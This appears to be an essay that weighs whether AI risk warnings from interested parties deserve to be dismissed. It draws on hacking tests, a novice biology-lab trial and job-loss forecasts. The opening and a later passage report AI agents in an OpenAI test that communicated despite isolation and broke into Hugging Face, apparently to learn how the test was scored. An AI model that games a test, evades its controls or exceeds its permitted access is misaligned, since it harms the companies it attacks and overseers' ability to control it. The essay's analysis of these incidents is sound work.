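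Evidence from outside a simulation came that July, when OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own. Some of the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another non-profit, investigated. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another, although OpenAI meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored.

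METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it used about $400,000 of free computing credits and let OpenAI remove non-public information from the report. It said that, apart from removals noted in the report, OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions. METR also admitted that it made some editing decisions partly to keep companies willing to invite investigators in.

The attack shows that AI agents could break into a real company, which AISI's simulations could not show. It doesn't test Anthropic's claim directly, because the agents ran on OpenAI's models and hundreds of them worked together. Dismissing the Mythos warning as marketing misled people about how good the model was at hacking. It is still unclear whether it also misled them about the model's ability to break into well-defended systems.

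### Can a chatbot teach a novice to make a virus?

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training make biological weapons. Such warnings are among the main arguments for restricting open-weight models, so people who suspect that Anthropic wants to shut out those models have reason to distrust this warning.

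Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested the idea in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The participants worked without guidance on five tasks resembling steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The main measure was how many completed the three central tasks. Staff who assessed the results didn't know which group anyone was in.

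| | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three central tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| What experts and skilled forecasters had predicted | 27% | 12% |
| Succeeded at growing cells, the easiest central task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

If the forecasters had been right, about 21 people in the AI group would have finished, but only four did. The models often gave wrong answers on the task involving genetic sequences. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the weeks, people using AI lost confidence in it, while people without it became more confident that it would have helped them.

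The trial can't show that AI made no difference. So few people finished in either group that, by Hong and colleagues' calculation, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. Someone who thought it equally likely that AI doubled the odds or did nothing should, based only on the lack of a significant result, lower the probability of a doubling from 50% to about 40%. People with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62.

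The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by AI companies, paid for part of the trial and had a seat on its advisory board. It is unclear which result the companies would have preferred, since a large effect would have supported their warnings and a small one made their products look safer.

The trial used models such as Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5, with some of their safety filters switched off. AI companies have released much stronger models since, and Hong and colleagues warned against using their result as a worst-case estimate. People who doubted that mid-2025 chatbots could turn novices into virologists were closer to the truth, so discounting that claim led to a more accurate view. But Anthropic had only said that it couldn't rule the danger out, and the trial was too small to rule it out either. It is still undecided whether the doubters are right about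 newer models.

### Amodei's forecast for office jobs

In May 2025 Dario Amodei told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* that within one to five years AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20%. He gave the interview after spending the day on stage promoting a new model. He said critics answered such warnings with "You're just hyping it up." The next month Jensen Huang of Nvidia complained that Amodei seemed to think AI was so frightening that only Anthropic should build it.

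The strongest evidence for Amodei comes from payroll records covering millions of American workers. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) compares jobs in which AI can do much of the work with jobs in which it can't. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the most exposed jobs and grew by about 10% in the least exposed. Young workers' employment in the most exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the least exposed, up from a 15% gap a year earlier. This was mostly because employers hired fewer young workers, not because they dismissed more. Older workers had no comparable gap, and the researchers found no widespread loss of jobs across the economy.

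Economists disagree about whether AI caused this gap. David Deming of Harvard said in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) that hiring of junior staff began to fall about six months before ChatGPT appeared, and he suspected remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap remained after they allowed for remote work and interest rates but shrank when they allowed for education. It was also larger in their payroll data than in national surveys. They call their results descriptive and say they can't yet tell how much AI contributed.

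*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found that unemployment among recent graduates didn't jump in June, July and August 2026 compared with earlier summers. It also didn't rise significantly compared with unemployment among older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one made the graduates' rate nearly two percentage points higher, but this broader rate didn't rise significantly either.

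The two findings can both be true. A graduate who can't find work as a programmer and takes a job in a café isn't counted in the payroll figures for programmers, but isn't unemployed. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) cites Federal Reserve Bank of New York figures for the second quarter of 2026, when 5.6% of recent graduates were unemployed but 42% were in jobs that don't usually need a degree.

So far the economy looks nothing like Amodei's forecast. American unemployment was about 4% in the summer of 2026 and would have to more than double to reach 10%. But the forecast covered May 2026 to May 2030, and Fairlie and Wu's data end three months into that period. Doug Elmendorf, a former director of the US Congressional Budget Office, said in the Harvard Gazette's *Why AI hasn’t triggered mass layoffs — yet* (2026) that the effects so far have "very little predictive power" for the next five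 to fifteen years. He thinks significant job losses are very likely over the coming decades, though he expects most people who lose their jobs to find new work.

It is too early to tell whether dismissing Amodei's forecast was right. The forecast will also be hard to score later, because he said what AI "could" do and gave no probability. People who discounted it had good reason to doubt the earliest date, but any who concluded that AI wouldn't affect young office workers at all may well have been wrong.

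### Reassurances about jobs

Some of the people calming fears about jobs also have something to sell. One of them is Peter McCrory, head of economics at Amodei's company, Anthropic. In July 2026 he wrote that unemployment had not risen more among workers whose jobs include many tasks that people use Claude to automate than among other workers. *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that he also predicted AI would not noticeably raise unemployment over the following year.

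Anthropic sells Claude to employers, and fear of job losses could lead governments to tax or restrict it. But the company's interest can't be a reason to believe the opposite of whatever its staff say. Someone who believed the opposite of what both McCrory and Amodei say would have to believe that AI has already raised unemployment and that it never will.

Fairlie and Wu had no product to protect, and their findings on unemployment were much the same as McCrory's. Dismissing his claim about the present because of his employer therefore misled people. It won't be clear until July 2027 whether dismissing his forecast was also a mistake. If unemployment rises, he can still say that AI wasn't the cause.

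Another reassurance came from Apollo Global Management, a large investment firm. Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, studied 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 and found "no detectable employment effects" in those where people used AI most. Apollo gains if investors stay calm about AI, but the report also found that real wage growth in those occupations had fallen by 6.7%, with the lowest-paid workers affected most.

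The record of dismissing the claim about employment is mixed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found no widespread loss of jobs, but they did find a fall in employment among the youngest workers, which an average over all ages can hide. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, notes that other researchers have found similar falls in hiring of young workers in the United States and Britain. The studies also disagree about pay, with Brynjolfsson and colleagues finding little sign so far that AI was affecting basic wages.

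The investment bank Goldman Sachs made a forecast that can be compared directly with Amodei's. According to Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs*, the bank expected unemployment to rise by about half a percentage point while workers adjust, and doubted that AI would greatly reduce employment over the next decade. It is also still unclear whether dismissing this forecast would be a mistake. A rise in unemployment to 10% would prove Goldman wrong, but a half-point rise could be hard to distinguish from the economy's normal fluctuations.

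The consulting firm Accenture, which helps companies adopt AI, was much vaguer. It reported that 52% of top executives expected AI to increase entry-level hiring. This forecast gives no amount or date, so nobody can check whether it was right.

### A real danger and a self-serving rule

Companies usually describe a danger and propose a remedy together. The strength of the evidence for the danger doesn't depend on whether the remedy mainly helps the company or other people.

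| Danger | Proposed response | Who proposed it | What the proposer stands to gain or lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake text | Releasing a model in stages | OpenAI | Time to study the model, and some publicity |
| AI hacking | Limiting a powerful model to chosen firms | Anthropic | Control over who gets it first |
| AI hacking | Security updates, access controls and keeping logs | AISI | Little |
| Job losses | A tax of about 3% on AI companies' revenue | Amodei | Part of his company's revenue |
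| Agents that break rules | Independent investigations | METR | More work and influence |

Anthropic and AISI were responding to the same hacking results. Someone can object to Anthropic deciding which firms get the strongest model and still install security updates. Willison passed on another remedy from Drew Breunig, who noticed that the model did better in AISI's tests when AISI paid for more computing time. Breunig concluded that defenders would have to outspend attackers on AI. He may be right, and that spending would also make AI companies a lot of money, much as DuPont expected to profit from replacing CFCs.

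Amodei's proposed 3% tax on AI companies' revenue would cost Anthropic money, and he said it was "obviously" not in his economic interest. This makes the proposal look sincere, but it doesn't mean the tax would work. Axios wrote that it could raise trillions of dollars if AI advances as he expects. To raise $1 trillion, AI companies would need about $33 trillion of revenue, which is more than the American economy produced in 2025.

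Organizations outside the AI companies can also have a stake in risk claims. The Decoder reported that, after the Hugging Face attack, METR called for independent investigations into why AI agents misbehave, with deep access for researchers. METR does this kind of work, so it would benefit. The proposal's merit depends on whether companies' own reports leave out important facts.

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that some researchers still recommended staged release after the argument over GPT-2 had ended, although it fails if the model leaks. In 2022 somebody leaked the image generator Stable Diffusion 12 days after its makers began offering limited access.

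### What no test can settle yet

No experiment can show whether AI will cause human extinction. In the historical cases, independent agreement and checkable predictions were the best ways to tell warnings that people wrongly dismissed from claims they rightly doubted. The extinction warning has some independent agreement, because many researchers outside the AI companies share the fear. But these researchers have mostly read the same arguments, and they can't repeat a measurement as Chrysler could by changing a clock.

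Jacob Coxon wrote that people building AI believed it could kill everybody by the end of the decade. This prediction is hard to check. If AI hasn't killed everybody by then, they can say they only meant it was possible, or that people acted on the warning in time. If it has, nobody will be left to assess the dismissals.

People can already check some of the steps that might lead to human extinction. One is that AI agents will work around the limits their developers set. Agents did this at Hugging Face, and one of the investigators called it "a major warning shot" in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence. How much this should raise anyone's fear of extinction depends on how likely such an incident would be even if AI never becomes that dangerous.

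Suppose a listener puts the chance that AI seriously threatens human survival at 10%. If an incident like this had a 90% chance of happening when the threat is real and a 50% chance when it isn't, the listener's estimate should rise to about 17%. The 50% figure might well be right, since careless testing of a capable program could produce a break-in without leading to anything worse. The agents were trying to cheat in a test, and OpenAI was able to stop them.

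Another weakness is that AI companies control access to much of the evidence. METR could study the agents only because OpenAI invited it in, and OpenAI decided which non-public details METR could publish. The problem is less serious than it was with leaded petrol, whose makers paid for almost all the research on it, because the British government funds AISI, which runs its own tests. But the companies still know far more about their unreleased models than anyone else does.

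Reassurances about extinction are no easier to check. Huang said there has been too much alarm about AI, and Trump called the danger a hoax, but neither statement includes a prediction that can be tested. It is not yet known whether people were right to dismiss either side's claims because of its motives.
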